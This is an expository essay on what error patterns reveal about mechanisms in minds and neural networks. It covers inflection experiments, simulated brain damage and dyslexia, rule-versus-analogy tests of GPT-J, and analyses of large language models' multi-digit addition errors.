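In English the regular pattern is also by far the most common, so a rule and a preference for frequent patterns lead to the same errors. German plurals help tell these mechanisms apart because none of the five main plural endings covers a majority of nouns. Marcus and colleagues argued in 1995 that the default is -s, which only about 4% of nouns take, and that networks would instead extend a frequent ending to new nouns.

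McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, tested this with 24 invented nouns. Half rhymed with real German words, and half sounded unusual, like "Bnöhk" and "Plaupf". They collected plurals from 150 German speakers and from 25 copies of an encoder–decoder network:

| Ending | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, unusual nouns | Network, rhyming nouns | Network, unusual nouns |
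|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3% | 44.7% | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| -(e)n | 25.0% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| -er | 17.4% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| -s | 4.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

As Marcus had predicted, the network gave unfamiliar nouns -e, the most frequent ending for nouns of this type. Contrary to his prediction, the speakers used -s for only 6.4% of the unusual nouns, and their use of -(e)n increased as well.

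The table shows that this network is a poor model of German speakers, but it is much weaker evidence about how the network works internally. A blended mechanism might produce -e 91.7% of the time because most of the similar nouns it has learned take -e. A network with a separate component that adds -e by default could produce the same figure.

Beser (2021), in *Falling Through the Gaps*, trained a transformer and a recurrent network on the same English verbs. The two networks gave the same answers for 94.6% of the test verbs and 88.9% of the irregular ones. In this case, the training data rather than the architecture seem to have determined most of the answers.

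Beser also tested 63 Russian verbs that have no accepted first-person singular in the present tense. Russians cannot comfortably say "I vacuum", for example. Both networks produced a form anyway. This is another difference from people, but it doesn't favour either mechanism, because a default rule that applied to every verb would also produce a form.

### Types of error in transformers

Ma and Gao classified their transformers' errors by hand. They trained 32 versions, five copies of each, and tested them on 60 regular and 20 irregular verbs that were not in the training data.

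| Verbs | Error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Irregular form | 144 | 57.3% | "foun" for "fine" |
| Regular | Stem copied wrongly | 92 | 36.7% | a missing sound in "unleashed" |
| Regular | Wrong regular ending | 15 | 6.0% | -d in place of -t on "coach" |
| Irregular | Regular form | 2,755 | 89.8% | "seeked" for "seek" |
| Irregular | Wrong irregular pattern | 279 | 9.1% | "aboud" for "abide" |
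| Irregular | Pattern absent from training | 34 | 1.1% | "forgroo" for "forgo" |

The 89.8% is weaker evidence for a rule than it appears, because the transformers were never trained on these verbs. They failed on 3,068 of 3,200 attempts at an irregular verb, or 96%. A system that was never trained on "sought" is unlikely to produce it, whatever its mechanism. A child who says "comed" has usually heard "came" many times, so the two kinds of overregularization aren't comparable.

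Ma and Gao see signs of partly symbolic learning in the effects of frequency. **Type frequency** is the number of different words that follow a pattern, and **token frequency** is the number of times those words occur. Regular verbs were more sensitive to type frequency and irregular verbs to token frequency. This resembles the selective influence that Sternberg asks for, but the evidence is weak. The effect of type frequency on regular verbs averaged 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Accuracy on irregular verbs was too close to zero to fall much, and in another experiment it rose when irregular verbs made up a larger share of the types.

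Ma and Gao ran a more direct test on versions of the network that wrote the label "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense. They replaced the network's label with the correct one. In one version, this raised accuracy from 10% to 54% on irregular verbs and from 96.7% to 99% on regular verbs. Many of that version's errors therefore came from mislabeling verbs, and it could often produce the right irregular form once it had the right label. But the researchers had trained it to use labels, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network has a separate step for classifying verbs as regular or irregular.

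### Why the overall error rate says so little

Large language models now do well on invented words without any special training for the task. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages: Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They compared the answers with those of 40 native speakers per language. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, failed almost completely. The other five, including ChatGPT-4 and Grok 3, showed no significant overall difference from people and did better than people in English, where the speakers averaged 84.8%. Accuracy followed a language's number of speakers more closely than its grammatical complexity, although four languages are few for such a comparison.

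The scoring gave one point for the expected regular plural and none for anything else, so "sungi" for "sungus" counted as an error, as did a typing slip like "macumber" and an irrelevant answer like "tree" for "watellite". "Sungi" is by far the most informative of these errors, since it looks like an analogy with "fungi", but a percentage correct gives all three the same weight. The correct answers don't help much to identify the mechanism either, because a rule and a comparison with similar Spanish nouns both turn "damino" into "daminos".

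Comparing answers word by word can separate two theories that predict the same overall rate. Suppose a theory based on rules and a theory based on analogy both predict that half of 100 invented adjectives will form their noun with -ness, but they disagree about 46 of the words. If a system uses -ness half the time, its overall rate fits both theories, however many words the researcher tests. But suppose the system's answers on the disputed words match the true theory 70% of the time and the false one 30% of the time. Each disputed word then adds, on average, 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34 nats, of evidence for the true theory, so about nine such words are enough for odds of 20 to 1.

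### Rules against analogy in GPT-J

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They chose GPT-J, an early open model, because its training text is public. This let them fit two simpler programs to the same words and see which better predicted the model's choices.

The rule program, by Albright and Hayes, compares pairs such as "available" and "availability", merges changes shared across pairs into increasingly general rules, and scores each rule by how reliably it works. It applies the highest-scoring matching rule to a new adjective.

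The analogy program, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores every pair and adds up the new adjective's similarity to the stored ones:

support for -ness = Σ similarity(new adjective, stored adjective with a noun in -ness)

It does the same for -ity and chooses the ending with more support. Each program had two versions, one that counted each distinct word once (by type) and one that counted every occurrence (by token).

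The test used 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings. With 12 different prompts, Hofmann and colleagues checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun in -ity or the noun in -ness. The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Adjectives in | Rules, by type | Rules, by token | Analogy, by type | Analogy, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
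| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The programs always agree on adjectives in -able and -ish, so these words cannot distinguish them. They agree on only 54% of adjectives in -ive and -ous, where -ity and -ness are both common. For "pepulative", the rule program predicts "pepulativity" because of a reliable rule for adjectives in -tive. The analogy program, which counts every occurrence of a word, predicts "pepulativeness" because of similar words such as "manipulative", whose form "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, while "manipulativity" occurs only 26 times. GPT-J also chooses "pepulativeness".

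Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J generalizes by analogy, and the evidence supports this, but not very strongly. Counting by token seems to matter as much as analogy, since the analogy program that counts by type scored worst on both variable endings. For -ive, the token-based rule program wasn't significantly worse than the best program.

The margin is also small when counted in words. Across -ive and -ous, the token-based analogy program matched GPT-J's choices on about 6 more words in 100 than the token-based rule program did. If the two programs disagreed on 46 of the 100, GPT-J would have matched analogy on about 26 and rules on about 20. Flipping a fair coin 46 times gives a split at least that uneven almost half the time. Hofmann and colleagues report a significant advantage for -ous, but this rougher count treats the 12 prompts for each word as a single observation.

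Twenty-two English speakers responded to the same invented adjectives. Their majority choices best matched the analogy program that counts by type, which agreed with them on 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous adjectives. GPT-J matched the speakers on 63.2% and 50.3%. GPT-4, a later and much stronger model, matched them on only 44% and 40%, which is worse than guessing. Applying a diagnosis based on human errors to a language model would therefore be risky.

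### Does an effect of frequency rule out a rule?

Hofmann and colleagues also argued against the possibility that GPT-J uses a rule for regular endings and analogy for the rest. If a rule creates "selfishness" afresh each time, it shouldn't matter how often the word appeared in training. To test this, they took nouns that occur in the training text with only one of the two endings and measured how much higher a log-probability GPT-J gave the real noun than its unattested rival. They compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times.

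The preference was stronger for the frequent nouns in all ten adjective classes they examined, including the most regular ones, and with every prompt. In relative terms, frequency made the least difference where GPT-J was already most confident. They conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the classes.

This is a good argument against a rule that works alone, and against a system that selects the rule and ignores memory whenever a word is regular. It is much weaker against a system that adds the contributions of rule and memory. Suppose a rule adds 8 log units in favour of -ness for adjectives in -ish, a weaker rule adds 2 for adjectives in -ous, and remembering a frequent noun adds 1 more in either class. Frequency then strengthens the preference by 12.5% for -ish and by 50% for -ous. These invented numbers reproduce both findings, even though a rule contributes to every answer.

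To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to weaken GPT-J's memory of nouns like "selfishness" and test whether the model still favored -ness for invented adjectives ending in -ish.

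## Damage in patients and in small networks

Psychologists can't choose which part of a person's mind to weaken, but strokes and diseases sometimes impair one ability and leave a similar one almost intact. The best-known cases involve reading aloud. English has regular words such as "mint" and exceptions such as "pint", and experimenters can add invented words such as "wint".

### Three reading disorders

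According to the **dual-route** theory, a skilled reader can pronounce a written word in two ways. A lexical route looks up the whole word in memory, and a rule route converts letters into sounds. "Pint" needs the lexical route, "wint" needs the rule route, and either route can handle "mint". Brain damage can cause three disorders that psychologists have explained by the loss of a route:

| Disorder | Typical failure | What survives | Explanation |
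|---|---|---|---|
| Surface dyslexia | Reads "pint" to rhyme with "mint" | Regular and invented words | Lexical route damaged |
| Phonological dyslexia | Cannot read "wint" | Most real words | Rule route lost |
| Deep dyslexia | Reads "river" as "ocean" and cannot read "wint" | Many concrete nouns | Rule route lost, and reading by way of meaning damaged |

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes extreme cases of surface and phonological dyslexia. One patient, KT, could read every regular and invented word but only 47% of exception words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Coltheart and others took this double dissociation as evidence for separate lexical and rule modules.

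WB's scores are stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than KT's. Exception words are harder than regular words, so KT's scores might come from general damage to a single system. WB's scores are harder to explain that way, because a blended mechanism that can read "mint", "tint" and "hint" should also read "wint" easily.

Deep dyslexia doesn't fit the loss of a single route. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) lists 12 symptoms that usually occur together. Besides errors of meaning, patients make visual errors ("sandals" for "scandal") and errors in a word's form ("class" for "classify"), and they find abstract words harder than concrete ones. Some errors resemble the written word in both appearance and meaning, such as "skirt" for "shirt". One patient read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony".

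Losing the rule route explains why these patients can't read invented words, but not why they make this mixture of errors. Theorists therefore proposed several faults in the route through meaning, with one causing the semantic errors and another causing the visual errors and the difficulty with abstract words. In 1987 Coltheart, Patterson and Marshall asked why nobody had observed patients with only one of these faults. Perhaps the parts of the brain involved lie close together, so a single injury tends to damage them all.

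### Regular and irregular verbs

Ullman, Corkin and colleagues (1997) applied the same reasoning to the past tense in *A Neural Dissociation Within Language*. Their patients with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs, and those with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular ones. The researchers concluded that the mental dictionary is part of declarative memory, which stores facts and events, and that grammatical rules belong to the procedural system, which handles skills.

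Listening experiments gave similar results. Hearing "gave" normally speeds up a person's recognition of "give", and hearing "jumped" does the same for "jump". Marslen-Wilson, Tyler and their colleagues found that five patients with damage to left frontal areas kept the effect for irregular verbs but lost it for regular ones. Tyler, De Mornay Davies and colleagues explain in *Dissociations in processing past tense morphology* that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, replied that a single system could produce such contrasts.

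In *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999) built a network to support that reply. It handled all verbs with the same kind of units but had separate groups of units for sound and for meaning. Damaging the meaning units mainly impaired irregular verbs, and damaging the sound units mainly impaired invented ones such as "wug". The sound of "take" suggests "taked", so the network needs the meaning to identify the verb. "Wug" has no meaning, so the network can only use its sound.

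Joanisse later described this theory as one in which a single type of processing mechanism is distributed across several brain regions. This is a good reply to the claim that one of the parts must contain a rule, but a weak reply to the claim that there are two parts, because the network has two parts and the experimenters damaged them separately.

If the theory is right, trouble with irregular verbs should accompany a loss of word meaning. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* notes that the two often occur together, for example in Alzheimer's disease. But some patients with damaged word meanings have no special difficulty with irregular verbs, and others have that difficulty even though their word meanings are intact.

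*The processing of English regular inflections* found that a final t or d slowed listeners down only when the end of the word followed the sound pattern of a regular inflection. This weakens an explanation of patients' trouble with regular verbs from McClelland and Patterson, who favour a single system. They suggested that patients struggle with "-ed" because the final t or d is hard to perceive.

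The rule theory has its own difficulties. *Broca's area and inflectional morphology* reports on German and Dutch speakers with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder associated with frontal damage. No patient had a selective impairment of regular inflection, and most had selective trouble with irregular forms. Damage spread across a single network gave a similar result. A later review, *Mental Time Travel and Time Reference Difficulties in Alzheimer's Disease*, reports that researchers have not consistently found the double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs. The evidence from verbs is therefore weaker than the evidence from WB's reading.

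### How to damage a network

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, identify five common ways to simulate an injury. If w is the strength of a connection, an experimenter can:

- sever connections, by setting each w to 0 with probability q;
- add random noise to the connections, replacing w with w + ε;
- remove units, by setting all the outgoing connections of some units to 0;
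- add random noise to the units' activity;
- scale every connection down, replacing w with s × w, where s is between 0 and 1.

All of these methods except scaling involve chance, so two lesions of the same size can have different effects. Experimenters repeat each lesion many times and average the results. Removing a cluster of neighbouring units resembles the damage from a stroke, while weakening every connection is closer to the damage from Alzheimer's disease.

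Early studies found that the method of damaging a network made little difference. Guest and colleagues show that it can matter, depending on the training data. They re-created a network that Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used in 2007 to explain why different brain diseases affect the naming of animals and artefacts differently. With one set of training items, noise in the connections impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts, while severing connections impaired both. With an earlier set of items from the same research group, severing connections impaired artefacts more than animals. Because the same damage had different effects with different training items, a researcher who knew only the network's design and the kind of lesion could have predicted the wrong dissociation.

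### Several kinds of error from one lesion

Hinton and Shallice (1991) damaged a simulated neural network to study the mixture of errors in deep dyslexia. The network, as Plaut and Shallice describe it, learned to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spelling. The words came from five categories, including animals and foods. The letters activated 40 intermediate units, which activated 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units.

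The clean-up units correct errors in the network's first response to a word. Suppose "cat" initially activates most of the features of a cat and a few wrong ones. Over several steps, the units strengthen features that belong together and suppress the others, until the pattern settles on the meaning of "cat". A stable pattern that nearby patterns move towards is called an **attractor**. Damage distorts the attractors, so the pattern may settle on the meaning of a related word instead.

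After each lesion, Hinton and Shallice compared the network's final pattern with the 40 correct ones. They counted the closest word as its response if the match was good enough and clearly better than the next best. Otherwise they recorded no response. They classified errors by whether the response shared a letter with the written word and whether it came from the same category:

| Response to "cat" | Type of error |
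|---|---|
| cot | Visual |
| dog | Semantic |
| rat | Mixed |
| mug | Unrelated |

With one exception, every type of lesion produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than chance. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings produced relatively more semantic ones. But even damage within the clean-up system, which never receives letters directly, produced visual errors more often than chance.

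Mixed errors are useful for testing whether visual and semantic errors have separate causes. If they do, some visual errors will still fall in the right category by accident, and some semantic errors will happen to share a letter. In this set of words, the chance that two words share a letter was v = 0.36, and the chance that they share a category was s = 0.18. With V purely visual and S purely semantic errors, independent causes should produce no more than this many mixed errors:

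V × s/(1 − s) + S × v/(1 − v)

For 100 visual and 50 semantic errors, the limit is about 22 + 28 = 50. The damaged network exceeded its limit for all but one type of lesion. Visual and semantic similarity therefore affected the same responses, even though a single lesion had caused the errors.

This is strong evidence against inferring a separate fault from each type of error. It doesn't help much in deciding whether readers also have a rule route, because the simulation covered only reading through meaning, on the assumption that deep dyslexics had already lost any rule route.

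Three patients are a problem for the simulation because they make semantic errors but few visual ones. For at least two of them, researchers placed the damage at a later stage, where the brain retrieves a word's pronunciation. The 1991 network had no such stage, but Plaut and Shallice added one.

When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right, but no more than 34% in any other category. A second copy, with the same design but different random starting weights, did not show this effect. A neuropsychologist who examined only the first network might have wrongly concluded that it had a module for food.

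### Concrete and abstract words

In David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), a single network produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. Patients had shown both halves of this pattern. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while another, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. PW's pattern is typical of deep dyslexia, and in 1993 CAV was the only known patient with the reverse pattern.

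Plaut used one of the networks that he and Shallice had built. It mapped letters to a meaning and then the meaning to a pronunciation, with clean-up units for both meaning and sound. It learned 40 words, and each of its hidden and clean-up layers had ten units. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, on the assumption that people know more about the properties of a table than about those of justice.

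The two main lesions had opposite effects on average:

| Damaged connections | Words more impaired |
|---|---|
| From the letters to the first hidden layer | Abstract |
| To the clean-up units for meaning | Concrete |

Concrete words, with their many features, make more use of the clean-up system. If the first guess contains most of the right features, those can help restore the rest. Abstract words have fewer features, so they depend more on an accurate first guess from the letters.

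Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size. Random damage at either site could produce either deficit, as Malharin and Magnuson (2023) explain in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*. For example, cutting connections from the letters usually hurt abstract words more, but some random cuts there hurt concrete words more. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have equally severe damage to the same part and differ only in which connections they lost. Plaut took this as a reason for caution about theories based on single patients.

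Malharin and Magnuson repeated the test in a simpler network, which mapped a word's sounds directly to its meaning and had connections among the meaning units instead of a clean-up layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and damaged ten copies of each version. Damaging the connections from sound to meaning produced double dissociations at every level of severity, from 10% to 80% of connections. Damaging the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words. Even this simple network therefore had some division of labour.

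Some opposite deficits would occur among 100 damaged copies even if damage affected both kinds of word equally. With 20 abstract words, one failure changes the score by 5 percentage points. If each word independently had an even chance of surviving, about 5 copies in 100 would show a gap of 25 points or more, roughly half in each direction. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* gave this bell-curve explanation for past-tense networks. It can't explain the one-sided effect of damage among the meaning units, though, because chance would produce gaps in both directions.

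### Why network size matters

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), John Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged small networks trained on two tasks and asked whether the dissociations they found would also appear in larger networks. Bullinaria's review, which covers their fuller 1995 study, reports that as the networks grew, apparent double dissociations between regular and irregular items became single ones, with the regular items surviving longer.

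This follows from how such networks learn. In Bullinaria's reading network, training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", because the two words need similar changes to the connections. Training on "pint" worsened it, and training on "comb" had almost no effect. Training on one regular word therefore helps the network pronounce others, so it learns regular words sooner and more securely than exceptions of the same frequency.

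We can work out the effect of damage from the total input to an output unit. In one of Bullinaria's simulations, a unit that should be on counts as correct if its total input is above 2.2. Suppose the total is 8 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network, removing half the connections at random has about the same effect as halving every connection, so the totals fall to about 4 and 2, and only the regular item is still correct. Uniform scaling cannot produce the opposite result, because the regular item's total stays twice as large.

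Small networks can break this pattern. Suppose an output unit receives one input of +5 and another of −3, for a total of 2. Removing the first input changes the total to −3 and reverses the answer, so the network's response to the item depends on that single connection. Bullinaria measured each input as a fraction of the total and found many fractions well above 1 in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few in one with 100. He estimates that reliable results may require tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

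The small size of Plaut's networks is a serious problem for the finding that damage at one site could produce either deficit. The hidden layers had only ten units each, so a few influential connections could have caused the reversals. Averaging over many lesions should remove such accidents, and the two sites still had opposite effects on average. The experiment is worth repeating with much wider layers to see how many reversals remain.

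### Does Plaut's network have modules?

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's average result but denies that it contradicts his own. Plaut's network has distinct pathways, and each kind of word depends more on one of them. He thinks the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged places "modules", a word Bullinaria would prefer to avoid.

The disagreement matters more if a module must be a part that one kind of word does not need. Plaut's network can be damaged in two separate places, the letter connections and the clean-up units, but concrete and abstract words each rely on both, to different degrees. Similarly, injuries to different areas of the visual cortex can affect different parts of the visual field, but no natural boundary divides the cortex into modules.

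Plaut's main claim, that a double dissociation doesn't require modules, still holds. Bullinaria and Chater's result applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and no distinct pathways. In those networks, damage should affect irregular items before regular ones, provided that both are equally frequent.

### Frequency and faulty training

English rarely meets that last condition. Its irregular verbs tend to be common, because speakers gradually regularize or abandon the rare ones. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported a past-tense network in which damage impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater would predict. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones, and Bullinaria argues that this difference caused her result.

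Bullinaria then varied the frequencies in a network with 100 hidden units. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. With only one kind of damage, this pattern could be just a resource artefact. But removing units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates, so by choosing how much of each to remove, he could produce a genuine crossover in a network without separate pathways. He describes this as a careful balancing act, and it is much less natural than Plaut's explanation, but it means that even the narrower claim has exceptions.

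McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, obtained a crossover more easily by interfering with learning. They trained the same past-tense network under three conditions:

| Condition during training | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed at the start | 75% | 22% |
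| Regular ending missing from 60% of examples | 38% | 97% |

The third condition imitates a child who often fails to hear the "-ed". The network is undamaged, but it learned from examples in which many regular verbs had no ending. McClelland and Lupyan don't claim it is a realistic model of such children, whose hearing problems would also affect some exceptions. But it shows that a selective failure on regular verbs can come from the training data.

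None of these simulations reproduces WB, who read 90% of real words and no invented ones. In Bullinaria's reading network, similar words made up for the lack of practice with invented ones. When "tint" had an error score of 0.00022, "wint" had a score of only 0.000001. This is evidence against the idea that WB couldn't read the invented words simply because they were new. Bullinaria's single-route networks could reproduce surface dyslexia, including its characteristic errors, but not phonological dyslexia.

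A second pathway through meaning would help explain WB's reading, because "wint" has no meaning to look up. WB could have lost the direct pathway from letters to sounds and kept this one. That is evidence for two pathways, but the lost one need not have contained explicit rules, since a network trained on both "tint" and "pint" could have done the same. Another of Bullinaria's simulations casts some doubt on this explanation. When he trained a network on spelling, sound and meaning together, it tended to reach meaning by way of sound, so a reader may not have a direct pathway from spelling to meaning good enough to read 90% of words.

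## What the errors of large language models suggest from the outside

People outside OpenAI can't remove parts of GPT-5 as Plaut removed connections from his networks, but they can give it thousands of problems and study its mistakes. Addition suits this work because every sum has one right answer, which a simple written procedure always finds. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no model can have memorized their sums. A model that gets long sums right must have some general method, and its errors may show what that method is.

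### Misaligned numbers and missed carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked large models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. One of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so the error rates don't describe the newest systems. More recently, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) noted in *Close enough?* that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for large calculations, but still make mistakes.

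Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Bie and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the usual written method of lining up the two numbers, adding each column from right to left, and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Two kinds of mistake were common.

In a **misalignment** error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by one or more places. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment. The test allows shifts of up to ten places and requires the first six digits to match, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time.

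In a **close carry** error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. An error passes the test if the first wrong digit from the left is one too large and the column to its right totals 9, or if the digit is one too small and that column totals 10, including any carry into it. About 20% of columns have one of these totals, and a wrong digit chosen at random would have the required value about one time in nine, so random mistakes would pass about 2% of the time.

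| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the unexplained answers were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

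A misaligned answer begins with the correct sum of the wrong pairs of digits, while a close carry error usually has the right pairs and the wrong carry. This is good evidence that pairing and carrying can go wrong separately, but much weaker evidence about the part that does the adding, because even a thoroughly blended adder would correctly add the wrong digits if it received them. Some of these models can also write out hidden working before they answer, so a number may have shifted in that text rather than inside the network.

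### Why multiples of three were easier

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so any other length leaves a shorter token at the end. For example, it splits 123456 into 123 and 456, but 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7.

Bie and colleagues then checked whether the rate of misalignment rose and fell regularly with length. They found a strong cycle of three for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and none for the three models that use one token per digit. They inferred that Claude splits numbers into groups of three digits because Anthropic's token counter goes up by one for every three digits.

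The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them isn't an experiment. But Bie and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and Strouse, who used separators to make GPT-4 group digits from the right, which improved its accuracy. Together, these results make tokens a convincing explanation of the cycle. They don't show that longer tokens are worse overall, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors.

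The cycle is a systematic error, but it comes at least partly from how the text is split into tokens. An observer who didn't know about tokens might have taken it for a sign that the network uses separate methods for different lengths.

### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes its answer from left to right must write the first digit before it has worked through the columns that determine the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, suggest that models deal with this by using a **heuristic**, a shortcut that gives the right answer on many inputs and fails predictably on the rest. For each digit, the model predicts the carry from only the next column to the right.

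Take 147 + 255, which is 402. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. The units add up to 12, so they send a 1 to the tens, which then reach 10 and send a 1 to the hundreds. A model that looks only at the tens can't tell whether this will happen. If t is the sum of the tens digits, the carry into the hundreds is one of two values:

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For t = 9 the two values are 0 and 1, and the heuristic picks one at random, so it starts the answer with 3 half the time. For 147 + 293, t is 13 and both values are 1, so the heuristic always correctly starts the answer with 4.

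Baeumel and colleagues tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, got the first digit right:

| Type of sum | Example | Heuristic predicts | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
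| Tens add up to more than 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The errors occurred almost entirely where the heuristic predicts them, which is strong evidence that the models handle these carries less reliably. But the models did much better than 50%, which a preference for one guess can't explain. If a model used only the hundreds and tens and guessed "no carry" 80% of the time, it would get about 80% right in the last row and 20% in the third. The two scores should add up to about 100% whatever its preference. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must be using some information from the units.

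Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activity as they wrote the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes identified the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time and did notably better on the middle digit. The researchers take this as evidence that the models ignore the units. But a carry depends only on whether the units add up to at least 10, and a model could represent that fact without representing the last digit. A probe for the carry would have been a more direct test.

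### Does the predicted accuracy fit?

Baeumel and colleagues predict that the heuristic will get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers. They reason that t can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and that only t = 9 leads to a guess:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

Gemma scored 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%.

The calculation treats the 19 sums as equally likely, but only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9. If each digit is random and independent, t is 9 in 10% of sums, so the heuristic's accuracy is 90% + 5% = 95%. Three of the four scores are clearly above that.

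The original figure of 2.6% fits well because two mistakes cancel out. It comes from assuming that about 5% of sums are hard and that the models fail on half of them. With random digits, 10% of sums are hard, and Mistral failed on roughly a quarter of those, which also gives about 2.6%. The mistakes invalidate the exact fit but not the finding about where the errors occur.

For four numbers, Baeumel and colleagues predict 88% accuracy, and random digits give 85%. Their prediction is an upper limit only for a method that guesses without considering which carry is likelier, though they treat it as a general limit. When four digits add up to 7, for example, they produce a carry only if a 3 comes in from the next column, which is rare. A one-digit lookahead that always chose the likelier carry would get about 95% of the first digits right. If models do worse than that on four numbers, the short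 lookahead can't be the only reason.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at once and made almost no errors on the five sets. They gave it six-digit numbers so that a carry had to cross from one token to the next. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so a carry from the tens passes through to the thousands. On 100 such sums, accuracy dropped sharply at the thousands digit, but it did not drop when the hundreds digits produced the carry without one from the tens. Long tokens apparently moved the difficulty to a different digit without removing it.

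### A noisy carry as an alternative

A different explanation is that the model estimates the carry from all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. Bolton and colleagues credit this "noisy quantization" model to Wen and colleagues, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) derives its error rate. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, with t for the tens and u for the units, the estimate starts from:

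Φ = t/10 + u/100

The true carry is Φ rounded down. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ before rounding, so it makes mistakes mostly when Φ is close to a whole number. With an invented σ of 0.05, the two explanations predict these error rates for the first digit:

| Sum | Φ | One-digit lookahead | Noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 142 + 253 | 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
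| 152 + 251 | 1.03 | 0% | 27% |
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |

If the digits are random, this σ gives the right first digit in about 73% of sums whose tens add up to 9. That is close to Mistral's 77% and 71%, which the lookahead heuristic can't explain. But the noisy carry should also cause about three to five errors in the 300 sums that are easy for the heuristic, where Mistral made none and Gemma made two.

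Sums like 152 + 251 would separate the explanations well, because their tens digits add up to exactly 10. Bie and colleagues' close carry test can't separate them, because it groups missed carries where the digits themselves add up to 10 with those where the digits add up to 9 and receive a carry. Sorting their existing answers by this difference would be an easy way to test both ideas on larger models.

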